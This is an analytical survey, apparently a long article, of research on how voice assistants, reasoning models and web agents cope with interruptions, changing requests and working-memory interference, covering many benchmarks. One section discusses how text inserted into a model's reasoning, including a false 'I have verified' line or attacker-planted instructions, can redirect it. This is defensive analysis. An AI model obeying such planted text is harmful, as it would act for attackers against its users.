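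Dong and colleagues conclude that models have learned when to keep talking but often fail to understand why the user spoke. That is probably partly right, but the test may also demand too much, since nobody asked the models to be brief. For these cases, the researchers labeled each cue in recorded conversations by what the human speaker did after it. If the speaker wrapped up after "Yeah. Yeah.", the model has to wrap up too, even though another speaker might reasonably have carried on. Human annotators mostly agreed with these labels, but they saw the whole conversation, including what the speaker did next.

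A shortened answer is also hard for the judge to recognise, because it can read what the assistant said before and after the cue but not what the assistant would have said without the cue. The researchers instructed the judge to fail a response whenever the evidence was ambiguous.

Some assistants may be unable to adapt because the server finishes generating an answer before the user's device has finished playing it. If the system doesn't treat "Hmm?" as an interruption, the device may play the rest of the answer unchanged. This can't explain every failure, because Moshi generates its speech step by step while it listens, and its follow-through was still only 8.3 percent for shortening and 7.3 percent for simplifying.

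GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking through 93.8 percent of the cues that required no change and continued properly in 80.3 percent of those cases, or about 75 percent overall. By comparison, none of the GPT models in IHBench exceeded 31 percent after a filler "mm-hm". IHBench didn't include version 2.1, so some of the gap may come from the newer model. The task is also much easier for an assistant that never stopped, because it doesn't have to find its place again.

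Assistants still stop talking when they shouldn't. When the user made a remark to someone else, GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking only 3.2 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 31.9 percent. If a user tells a child to close the fridge during a cooking lesson, the assistant will usually stop and have to resume the lesson.

### One model to talk and another to think

The assistants in DuplexAct each use one model to handle the conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-Live pairs a full-duplex voice model with a reasoning model, GPT-5.5 at launch, that handles harder questions. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the two models share the conversation's context but run separately. The article also mentions an earlier system from Thinking Machines Lab that paired a conversation model with one that reasoned in the background.

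In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe how OpenAI connected the voice model to the reasoning model. Speech travels to and from the voice model on its own path, so a slow search doesn't delay the conversation. The server prepares the reasoning model at the start of the call and keeps it available. Other parts of ChatGPT still need the conversation as separate messages, so the server works out who spoke when and divides overlapping speech into messages. It treats the latest message as provisional until one speaker has held the floor for long enough.

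This could make recovery easier because the voice model controls when it speaks, so it can treat "mm-hm" as a sign to continue. But the design also creates more to keep track of. The reasoning model may have found five cheaper kinds of fish, while the voice model has described two and the user has heard about only one. To resume correctly, the voice model must keep track of which four the user hasn't heard about.

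*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, tested this kind of bookkeeping in November 2026. It compared GPT-Live (using GPT-5.6 Terra as its reasoning model), GPT Realtime 1.5, GPT Realtime 2, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live. In one part of the test, the assistant had to report five results aloud. A simulated user interrupted to ask for a pause or to ask a question, and the assistant then had to finish the report. The researchers had told every assistant in advance to resume unfinished reports.

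They measured how much information went missing:

omission rate = (items expected − items delivered) / items expected

An item counts as delivered only if the assistant said all of it either before the interruption or after resuming. If an assistant reporting five items finishes two, breaks off during the third and resumes with the fourth, it has left out 20 percent of the items. Starting the whole report again avoids omissions but counts as a failure to resume.

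Four of the five assistants left out at least 23 percent of the items on average, which is more than one item per report. Some of these omissions might have occurred because the stored record included speech the user never heard, rather than because the assistant lost count.

In another part of the test, the user made five requests at once and then added one, withdrew one or asked for one result first. No assistant, even GPT-Live with a separate reasoning model, obtained and reported all the required results in more than 55 percent of cases. According to He and colleagues, GPT-Live had completed 84.7 percent of the English tasks in another voice benchmark, from the company Sierra. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of changing a request, but an assistant that does well on ordinary tasks won't necessarily do well when requests change.

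Other tests of GPT-Live don't show whether it can resume. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted it with unrelated requests, but an assistant passed if its next reply dealt with the new request, even if it never returned to the old one. GPT-Live's score for timing also fell from 86 to 56 percent when a network delay of about 1.5 seconds was removed, probably because the delay had made some replies that began too early seem well timed.

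OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, but gives no result for returning to an interrupted task. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the two-model system that users receive, but its evaluations concern safety.

Research on similar designs doesn't settle the matter either. *SALMONN-duo* (2026) describes a system that is expected to answer an interrupting question and then resume the earlier conversation, but its tests on customer-service tasks turned off the simulated user's interruptions. *Context Spanning* (2026) describes a full-duplex speech model connected to an external language model, and reports weaker performance on interruptions, pauses, and conversations whose turns depend on one another.

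There is no good evidence yet that a separate reasoning model improves recovery, and GPT-Live's results on changed requests suggest that adding one doesn't solve the problem. Comparing GPT-Live with GPT Realtime 2 can't isolate the effect, because their voice models also differ. OpenAI lets developers choose which reasoning model to connect to GPT-Live, so a tester could keep the voice model the same, interrupt the same reports with several different reasoning models connected, and count the missing items. If a stronger reasoning model made no difference, the voice model would probably be causing the omissions.

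## What happens when an update arrives while the model is still working?

Suppose the user lowers the dinner budget from 80 to 50 pounds while the assistant is still choosing the menu. Its reasoning trace already contains calculations based on 80 pounds, and it has to work out which of them still hold. If it has also been shopping online, it may already have added the sea bass to the basket. Because it hasn't replied yet, it doesn't have to find its place in an explanation, as a voice assistant does after a spoken interruption.

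*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan et al., 2026) studied the first problem by inserting corrections into models' reasoning as they worked on maths and programming questions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) studied the second by changing agents' instructions partway through tasks on websites.

### Cutting a reasoning trace in two

Tests of reasoning models usually assume that nothing changes while the model thinks. To drop that assumption, Wu and colleagues split each run into two stages:

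Stage 1: M(q) → r(X)

Stage 2: M(q, r(X), u) → (r′, a′)

Researchers give the model a problem and stop it once it has written a fraction X of its reasoning. They insert the update, and the model finishes its reasoning and answers, working from the problem, its unfinished reasoning and the update. For each value of X, they measure how often the answer is correct for the updated problem.

The researchers first let the model finish without interruption, then cut the trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length. At 90 percent, the model has nearly finished solving the original problem when the update arrives. The update can arrive mid-sentence, but this doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers moved the cuts to paragraph breaks for Qwen3-8B only, the maths results followed the same pattern.

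The problems came from four established sets: school-level word problems from GSM8K, harder math problems from MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, which anyone can download. The researchers repeated the tests on a larger GPT-OSS model and on DeepSeek and Nemotron models. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

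### Problems that need the update

The researchers wanted updates that a model couldn't safely ignore. They used GPT-5 to alter an existing problem p into a new problem p′, and wrote an update u that restored the original, so that p = p′ + u. They checked every result by hand and kept over 80 percent unchanged.

In one example, the original problem describes a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length, and asks for the greatest possible perimeter. The third side must be shorter than the other two combined, so it is at most 15 and the greatest perimeter is 31. The altered version has two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length, and asks for the least possible perimeter, which is 22. The update restores the two sides of 8, the whole-number condition and the request for the greatest perimeter. A model that ignores the update will answer 22 instead of 31.

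That is a much bigger change than a cut in the dinner budget. The researchers told GPT-5 to alter at least four details of each maths problem where possible, so after the update, little of the tested model's earlier work may still be usable. These problems test whether a model can take in new information, but they are a weaker test of whether it can keep the parts of its reasoning that still hold.

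For programming, GPT-5 was given nearly the opposite instructions, which were to change as little as possible and leave the solution method intact. An update might correct the size of a list or the name of a function. Some updates also included sample cases that the model could use to check its program.

Because every maths update restores a published problem, a model might have seen the answer in training. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave the models the altered problems without the updates and compared their replies with the original answers. Hardly any matched, so the models weren't recognising a familiar problem and reciting its answer. But the check doesn't cover recall after the update, when the model has the original problem and is more likely to recognise it. Such recall would make the models look better at updating than they are.

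### Late updates and self-doubt

Updates generally reduced accuracy, and late updates reduced it most, by up to 60 percent. Many of the failed traces contain what the researchers call self-doubt, although the doubt is about whether the update is correct. In these traces, the model often returns to its original reasoning.

In the paper's main example, a jury in a programming problem gives each band a score in the range [0, y]. The update corrects the range to [1, y], so each band can receive y different scores rather than y + 1. With three bands and y = 5, this reduces the number of possible sets of scores from 6³ = 216 to 5³ = 125.

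One model reread the problem and went back and forth between the original range, which started at 0, and the user's correction, which started at 1, before it began to consider the new range. This hesitation is odd, since a correction always contradicts what it corrects. The published extract ends there, so it doesn't show how the doubt led to a wrong answer.

Self-doubt appeared in roughly 80 percent of the errors that followed updates. GPT-5 classified the errors, and the researchers agreed with it on 44 of the 50 traces they labelled themselves. Self-doubt was more common in maths than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS-20B.

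The 80 percent figure doesn't explain the 60 percent drop, though. It comes from updates inserted 30 percent of the way through the trace, while the largest losses came from later updates, when the model also had more outdated work to discard. The researchers also looked for doubt only in failures. Models may have hesitated just as often before answering correctly, in which case hesitation alone wouldn't cause the failures.

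A second published example doesn't help, because it pairs a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon with a trace about colouring the lines of a grid. The trace ends with 82, which appears to be correct for the grid.

### A sentence in the model's own voice

The researchers' remedy, called prompt guidance, needs no training. They surround the update with a few sentences written as the model's own thoughts, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The model then continues as if it had decided to accept the change.

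Prompt guidance removed the loss of accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. On AIME and programming problems it recovered only part of the loss, and Qwen3 remained especially unreliable at programming. This suggests that accepting an update is only part of the difficulty, since the model must also find everything in its earlier work that depended on the old version. Reworded guidance worked about equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact phrasing.

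Very small models may need more help. In a comparison of three sizes of Qwen3 on the two easier sets, the versions with 8 and 32 billion weights kept their accuracy, but the version with 1.7 billion lost up to 75 percent of its accuracy.

A model usually writes less if it continues after an update than if it starts again. If it restarts after completing a fraction X of its reasoning, it writes about 1 + X times as much as it would have without the change, assuming that both versions of the problem need equal effort. A restart at 90 percent therefore brings the total to 190 percent. When GPT-OSS-20B continued instead, it never needed more than 110 percent on programming problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same wherever the update arrived. This was probably helped by how small the programming changes were, since a plan for a program may need little revision when a limit or function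 name changes.

Continuing saves time, but this helps little if the answer is wrong. A model that restarts works from the corrected problem without any outdated reasoning, so it should match its usual accuracy. On AIME, continuing reduced accuracy even with guidance, so a user who cares more about a correct answer than a short wait should probably restart.

*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes an alternative called Think-with-Me, in which a model learns to accept outside feedback at the conjunctions that link its reasoning steps. The paper reports shorter reasoning and equal or better accuracy. These results don't show whether the same training would help a model when the facts change.

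### Should a model believe text in its own reasoning?

In Wu and colleagues' test, models were wrong to distrust the updates, because the instructions at the start of each conversation said that the user might send updates between special tags and asked the model to use them. Outside the test, the right response is less obvious. A reasoning trace normally contains only what the model wrote, so a sudden announcement there that the user has changed the problem is suspicious. Models that read web pages and other people's files also come across instructions planted by attackers, which they shouldn't follow.

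Prompt guidance doesn't address this danger. The guidance includes a statement that the model has verified the update's source, but the model has not done so. An attacker who could insert a false update could insert the same statement after it.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that doubt can also be useful. They altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had already solved. In some runs they inserted a false fact, such as a made-up rule for multiplying any two-digit number by 9. In others they added a wrong step, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

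The models usually recovered, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became more common just after the insertion. When the researchers instead reworded the reasoning without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and made more mistakes. Recovering from false or irrelevant insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

A model that accepted every insertion would do well on Wu and colleagues' updates, which are all genuine, but badly on von Recum and colleagues' false facts. A better test would mix genuine corrections with false ones and score models on telling them apart.

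Developers can make that easier by putting the update in a message from the user. Wu and colleagues tried this by ending the model's reasoning, adding the update as a user turn and letting the model respond. The models did better than when the bare update appeared in their own reasoning, though slightly worse than with prompt guidance. Partly for this reason, the researchers kept updates in the model's turn for their main experiments.

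But the comparison changes both where the update appears and whether it comes with guidance, because the user message had none. When neither version had guidance, the user turn did better. That suggests models give more weight to a correction from a user turn, which is what a developer would want. Formatting may also have hurt the user turn's results, since Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning and often broke the expected format after the interruption.

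*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can take in new input without closing the model's reasoning. It keeps the user's input, the model's private reasoning and its public reply in separate blocks of the key-value cache, and any of them can grow while the model works. This is possible because attention in most current models depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. By adjusting the query, the system can make new words from the user appear to follow the original request, even if the model has already written pages of reasoning.

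According to Yakushev and colleagues, existing models can take in clarifications and corrections this way without stopping and without extra training. However, the earlier reasoning is still based on the old information, so the model has to identify which parts are out of date.

### When the user wants an answer now

Users also interrupt because they are tired of waiting. In another set of tests, Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning early and demanded an answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning already done. But the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, some answers were up to ten times their usual length. In one programming task, the model filled its code with comments, including "I'm stuck", in which it debated the solution.

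When the researchers asked the models only to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic" and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the remaining space. Accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30 percent.

In one case, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 possible lottery draws would win a prize and that one of them would win the grand prize, so the probability it needed was 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, it wrote out the correct fractions but simplified them to 1 in 105.

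### Why closed models are missing

None of the main results come from closed models, because their interfaces don't let a tester interrupt the reasoning and add a sentence. As a substitute, the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and asked it to think in its visible reply, which they could edit. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to an update during its built-in reasoning.

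Some commercial agents read updates between actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a user sends a message while Anthropic's coding agent is working, the agent reads it once the tools it is running have finished, often within the same turn. If the user interrupts instead, the agent abandons the rest of the turn. A test that delivers updates between actions matches this behavior more closely than one that inserts them into a sentence of reasoning.

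### Changing the instructions of a web agent

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues published in April 2026, delivers updates between an agent's actions. It adapts 165 tasks from a benchmark of realistic websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and the shop's management system. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages, and its actions make lasting changes to the site.

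There are three types of update. In an addition, the user supplies a missing detail. In a revision, the user corrects a wrong one, and in a retraction, the user withdraws a condition. In tests with logic problems, a retraction withdraws a piece of evidence instead. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the initial requests and the updates, which together mean the same as the original task. The researchers reviewed them to make sure the agent needed each update to reach the right answer.

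Each agent first worked through the whole initial request. The testers then replayed its actions up to the 60 percent point, delivered the update and let the agent continue. In one task, the agent was comparing the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum in the city. In an unsuccessful run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and calculated the route again.

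To measure how quickly agents adapt, Zou and colleagues count the actions after the update:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took after the update before it succeeded on task i. The bracket equals 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is therefore the share of tasks the agent completed within ten actions of the update.

For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50 percent by ten actions and 55 percent by 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40 to 44 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33 to 38. All the curves flatten after about ten actions, so giving the agents that failed more time would have made little difference.

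For comparison, the researchers also ran each agent on the initial request without sending the update, and judged the result against the final request. The table gives success rates without and with the update, calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
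| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The updates clearly helped, and each agent did about equally well on all three types once it had received them. The types differed in how often an agent could succeed without the update. An agent that never receives a revision pursues the wrong goal, so it almost always fails. But Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without learning that the user had dropped a condition, perhaps because the condition made no difference to the answer or because Opus had ignored it from the start.

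### The cost of changing course

The no-update runs show how much an agent benefits from receiving the update, but measuring the harm from receiving it late would require a run in which the agent has the full request from the beginning. Zou and colleagues report no such run, although they could have used the original tasks for one. Opus failed 45 percent of the tasks with additions, and it might have failed nearly as many without interruption, because the websites are difficult.

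The figures for extra work have the same weakness. With additions, Opus wrote 138 more tokens per task than in the no-update runs, an increase of about 8 percent, while Haiku wrote 1,699 more, an increase of 44 percent. The average number of actions changed by less than one for every agent. With retractions, Opus wrote 1,061 fewer tokens and took eight fewer actions because the update made the task easier by removing a condition that Opus was still trying to satisfy in the no-update run. The reduction therefore doesn't show that Opus adapts efficiently.

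Another part of the study used requests that needed several corrections of different types. Opus succeeded on 5 percent of tasks with no updates, 21 percent after one, 36 percent after two and 42 percent after three. The scores rose mostly because the updates supplied missing information, not because Opus got better at handling interruptions. Its 42 percent is lower than its score for any single type of update, so several changes may be harder to absorb than one. DeepSeek's score fell by only one task after the third update, from 21.2 to 20.6 percent, yet Zou and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate later information.

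Late updates didn't hurt Opus, which succeeded on 47 percent of tasks when the update came 20 percent of the way through and 57 percent when it came at 80 percent. The researchers conclude that weaker agents do better with early updates. Their table isn't reliable on this point, because it gives identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four update positions, including the scores on each website.

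### Newer agents and better controls

Later studies include the uninterrupted runs that InterruptBench lacks. *ContinuityBench* interrupts GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through tasks from three existing benchmarks, then has them resume from wherever the work stood. Average success fell from 41.7 percent without an interruption to 28.0 percent with one.

The task stayed the same, so the loss comes from having to resume unfinished work. Depending on the run, the agent received no record of its earlier actions, a summary of them, or a summary and the full history. The summary alone worked better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings, so a longer record can hurt performance.

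*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a late update hurts performance. Its agents use imitation shopping, video and map sites on behalf of someone wearing a camera, such as smart glasses. The wearer might ask for the tortillas on the kitchen counter and then ask for a spread too. The researchers ran the same 200 tasks in three ways. In the first, the agent received the final request as text, with everything spelled out. In the second, it received the whole recording and all the wearer's messages before it started. In the third, it received them bit by bit as it worked.

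| Agent | Final request as text | Everything beforehand | Delivered during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.0% | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 92.0% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.0% | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 41.5% | 41.0% |

On average, agents succeeded on 64.2 percent of tasks when they had all the information before starting and 63.4 percent when it arrived while they were working. On the 142 tasks in which the wearer changed the request, the rates were about 67 and 65 percent, calculated from the published figures. Timing therefore made little difference overall. Success rates fell far more when agents had to interpret the recording and the sequence of messages themselves.

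Late changes could still be harmful. Agents that received everything beforehand had to process the whole recording at once, which may have cancelled out some of their advantage. Many updates also arrived before the agent had anything to undo, and only 14.6 percent came when the website already matched the first request and needed changes to match the new one.

On 98 tasks, Chen and colleagues sent the new request either while the agent was working or after it had finished. When the request came afterwards rather than during the work, GPT-6.1 Terra's success rate fell from 89.8 to 81.6 percent, DeepSeek's from 73.5 to 53.1 percent, and Kimi's from 44.9 to 29.6 percent. In most of the tasks that DeepSeek lost with the later request, it found a suitable new item but left the old one selected.

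This is the reverse of what Labelbox reported for voice assistants, which failed less often when they could finish speaking before the new information arrived. Unlike a finished explanation, which can stand as it is, an order that has already been placed may need to be changed. Interrupting an agent that takes actions can therefore be better than letting it finish.

Agents also had more trouble when the recording, rather than a message, showed that a change was needed. In 15 tasks, later footage showed that an earlier choice was wrong. Four of the six agents did worse when they had to notice this during the work than when they had the whole recording beforehand, and none did better. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but noticing a change without being told is a different skill from following a new instruction.

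In all of these tests, the user's latest update is correct. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user makes a mistake. While an agent is fixing a software bug, a simulated user edits the same code in a way that looks reasonable but conflicts with the task. The researchers checked that the program would fail its tests even if someone combined the user's edit with the correct fix, so an agent can't pass by accepting the edit and adding its own work on top.

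Interference lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. A model's performance without interference didn't fully predict its loss. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without interference, at 76.5 percent, and eighth with it, at 62.7 percent.

In 63.3 percent of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Some agents missed the edit, and others deferred to the user. Deferring may not always be wrong, since the code belongs to the user, who may have had a reason for the change. Tan and colleagues score only whether the finished program passes its tests, so an agent gets no credit for pointing out the conflict and asking which version the user wants.

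## Do language models have a working memory, and what overloads it?

In most of the tests so far, the user changes something once or twice. If the dinner budget goes from 80 pounds to 50, then 65, then 60, all four figures stay in the conversation and the assistant has to choose between them. People also struggle to track a value that keeps changing. Psychologists study this as part of working memory, and researchers have adapted their tests for language models.

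### More than storage

Working memory involves both storing and manipulating information, according to *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024). Repeating a phone number mostly takes storage, while saying it backwards also takes manipulation. People can hold only a few items at once, and psychologists disagree about why. One theory, the executive attention hypothesis, attributes the limit to people's ability to keep their attention on relevant items while others interfere, rather than to storage.

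A model that can read its whole transcript has no trouble storing information, but it could still fail in the way this theory describes. The four budgets appear in similar sentences, so their keys are probably similar, and the model may spread its attention across all four or attend to the wrong one.

### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. Suppose n is 2 and the letters are B, F, B, K, K. The third letter matches the first. The fifth doesn't match the third, so the right answer is "no match", even though it repeats the fourth. With each new letter, the person has to drop an old one. Most people do much worse once n reaches 3.

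Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, using 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three levels. Eight letters in each sequence were matches. They scored the model with a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches the model labeled as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches it labeled as matches. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a model with a hit rate of 69 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent would score about 1.

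GPT-3.5's d′ fell to around 1 at 3-back, and the researchers concluded that its working memory capacity was about three, similar to a person's. Scores also declined when they gave feedback after each letter, asked for reasoning, or replaced the letters with positions on a grid.

The figure of three depends heavily on the researchers' decisions to set the threshold at 1 and to test nothing above 3-back. GPT-4 did far better at the same levels, but they didn't look for its limit because of the cost.

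### Doing a different task

In December 2024, Hu and Lewis offered another explanation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*. They reused the same letter sequences but made each model name the letters it was comparing, as in "a and k are different". This shows which comparison led to a wrong answer. A model that always names the previous letter is doing 1-back correctly, although the instructions asked for 2-back. In the example above, it would call the fifth letter a match.

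The table shows how often four of the models named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen performed the 1-back task almost throughout, whatever the instructions. Hu and Lewis then gave it short practice sequences and corrected each mistake, as they would with a person. In ten attempts, it never gave two correct answers in a row. An experimenter would conclude that a person with these results had misunderstood the instructions.

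Gemma started the 2-back test on the right task, but by about halfway through it had drifted, and its answers fitted 1-back better. Hu and Lewis then rewrote its earlier answers to contain 1-back errors, and the more errors they planted, the more Gemma went on making them. Correct answers in the history had a much weaker effect. They attribute GPT-3.5's middling scores to the same drift, though they publish the detailed analysis only for Gemma.

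At 10-back, the hardest level tested, Llama judged 84.75 percent of letters correctly after seeing worked examples of the easier levels. This score overstates its ability, because a model that always answered "different" would score 67 percent. Llama named the right letter 71.67 percent of the time. The published percentages are consistent with scoring all 24 letters, including the first ten, for which the right answer is "none". If Llama got those ten right, it named the correct letter for only about half of the remaining 14.

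The reply shows that three is not a general limit for language models and that GPT-3.5's score is a poor measure of capacity. Models may still have a limit. Llama seems to have understood the task, since up to 9-back it gave the highest probability to the letters the instructions called for, yet it still did worse as n rose. A psychologist could also call Gemma's drift a failure of working memory, since the executive attention hypothesis covers holding on to a goal despite distraction, but the drift doesn't show how many letters Gemma can hold.

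### When the same fact changes hundreds of times

Proactive interference is the disruption of memory for a newer item by older, similar ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test of it called PI-LLM. The model reads a list in which each of several keys (here, the word "key" just means a label) receives one value after another, and then has to give the latest value of each. A very small version might read:

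starter: soup; fish: cod; starter: olives; fish: hake; starter: asparagus; fish: sea bass

The correct answer is asparagus and sea bass. A list with k keys and n values per key contains k(n − 1) outdated values, or four in this example. The main test used 46 keys and between 3 and 400 values per key, so the longest lists held 18,354 outdated values and 46 current ones. The instructions name the keys both before and after the list, so there is little doubt about what to look for.

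Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b log n

Going from 10 updates to 20 therefore lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. The constants a and b differ between models. Mid-sized and large models both started near perfect accuracy. By 400 updates, all but one of the mid-sized models had dropped to zero, while the largest still did fairly well.

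At low interference, most wrong answers were values from just before the final one. As updates accumulated, models gave older and older values, and eventually some from the very beginning of the list and some that had never appeared in it. A model choosing at random among a key's values would have picked old ones as often as recent ones, so the errors at low interference show that the models had roughly the right place in the list.

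The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling the keys together, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain load and then collapsed.

The researchers scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Across 30 models, size predicted this score, but the length of the context window didn't. Together, the two explained only 26 percent of the variation between models.

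### Interference or a long answer?

More updates also make a longer list, so Wang and Sun ran a control in which the list stayed the same length. The list had 46 keys, with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but its accuracy was below 5 percent when it had to report all 46.

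This rules out the length of the list as the cause. Wang and Sun conclude that models have a limited capacity to resist interference, and that tracking more keys uses it up. However, the number of outdated values in the list didn't change either. Tracking more keys also meant writing a longer answer, and errors might build up over 46 lookups in a row. A tester could separate these two effects by naming all 46 keys at the start and asking about only one at the end.

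Their test of longer values has a similar problem. They joined several words into one, such as "AppleOrangeBanana", and every model scored below 40 percent with ten words per value. They compare this to the word-length effect, in which people remember fewer long words than short ones. But the decline could occur without a shared memory resource, because a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each word right would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the time.

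### Why telling a model to forget helps little

In earlier psychology experiments, people suffered less interference from old material when told to disregard it. Wang and Sun tried the same with models by inserting sentences such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the list. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Errors also began to cluster around the instruction, with models often giving a value from just before it. Telling a model that a new session was starting also had little effect.

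The researchers found that inserting a fake exchange worked much better than telling the model to forget the old values, though both left those values in the context window, where the model could still attend to them. In the fake exchange, the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user began a new list. With this break in the conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The model's continued access to the old values therefore can't fully explain why the instruction to forget worked less well.

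Models can evidently ignore much outdated text when the layout marks it as finished. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. The method also isn't suitable for ordinary use, because the assistant's answers in the fake exchange were made up.

Reasoning didn't help much. Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version, and in three pairs the reasoning version did no better. The comparison stops at about 100 updates because the reasoning models ran out of space for reasoning.

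All of these experiments ended by May 2025. A current reasoning model might go through the list one key at a time, and an agent might write a short program to find each key's last value. The PI-LLM results can't show how well either approach would work.

### A remedy inspired by sleep

If instructions can't make a model ignore old values, a change to its attention might. In March 2026, Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposed SleepGate, named after the theory that the brain weakens outdated memories during sleep. From time to time, a small added network examines the key-value cache and gives each entry i a retention score rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model then weights the entry in proportion to

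rᵢ^β · exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

This is the usual attention formula with an extra factor. Xie set β to 5, so a retention score of 0.01 divides an entry's weight by ten billion.

Xie trained a tiny model with 793,000 weights on made-up tokens to report the latest value of a single key. With SleepGate, it was right 99.5 percent of the time after five updates, 97 percent after ten, 73.5 percent after fifteen and 16.5 percent after thirty. None of the five alternatives exceeded 18 percent at any point.

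The comparison is weaker than it looks. The ordinary version of the model scored 8 percent even when the key had only one value and nothing could interfere with it, so it had barely learned to look up a value. All the versions trained for the same number of rounds, but only SleepGate's training included labels that marked outdated entries and direct practice at retrieving current ones. Its lead may come as much from that training as from forgetting. Xie also didn't test SleepGate on a full-sized language model.

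Xie's account of interference doesn't fit the PI-LLM results well either. Xie assumes that attention spreads evenly over all n values of a key, which makes the chance of a correct answer 1/n. At three updates that would be 33 percent, but Wang and Sun's mid-sized and large models were nearly perfect there.

Even if SleepGate worked on a large model, it would have to forget more carefully in a conversation, where outdated information can still matter. A user who has cut the dinner budget to 50 pounds may ask how much the change saved, and the model needs the old budget to answer.

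### A number that nobody wrote down

In all of these tests, the answer is somewhere in the text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that relying on such tests confuses memory with looking things up. They tested whether a model can retain something it has never written.

In their simplest test, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The model agrees, and the user asks whether the number is, say, 7. Each conversation contains one such question, and the researchers asked about every number 200 times. An honest player with exactly one number in mind should satisfy

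P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

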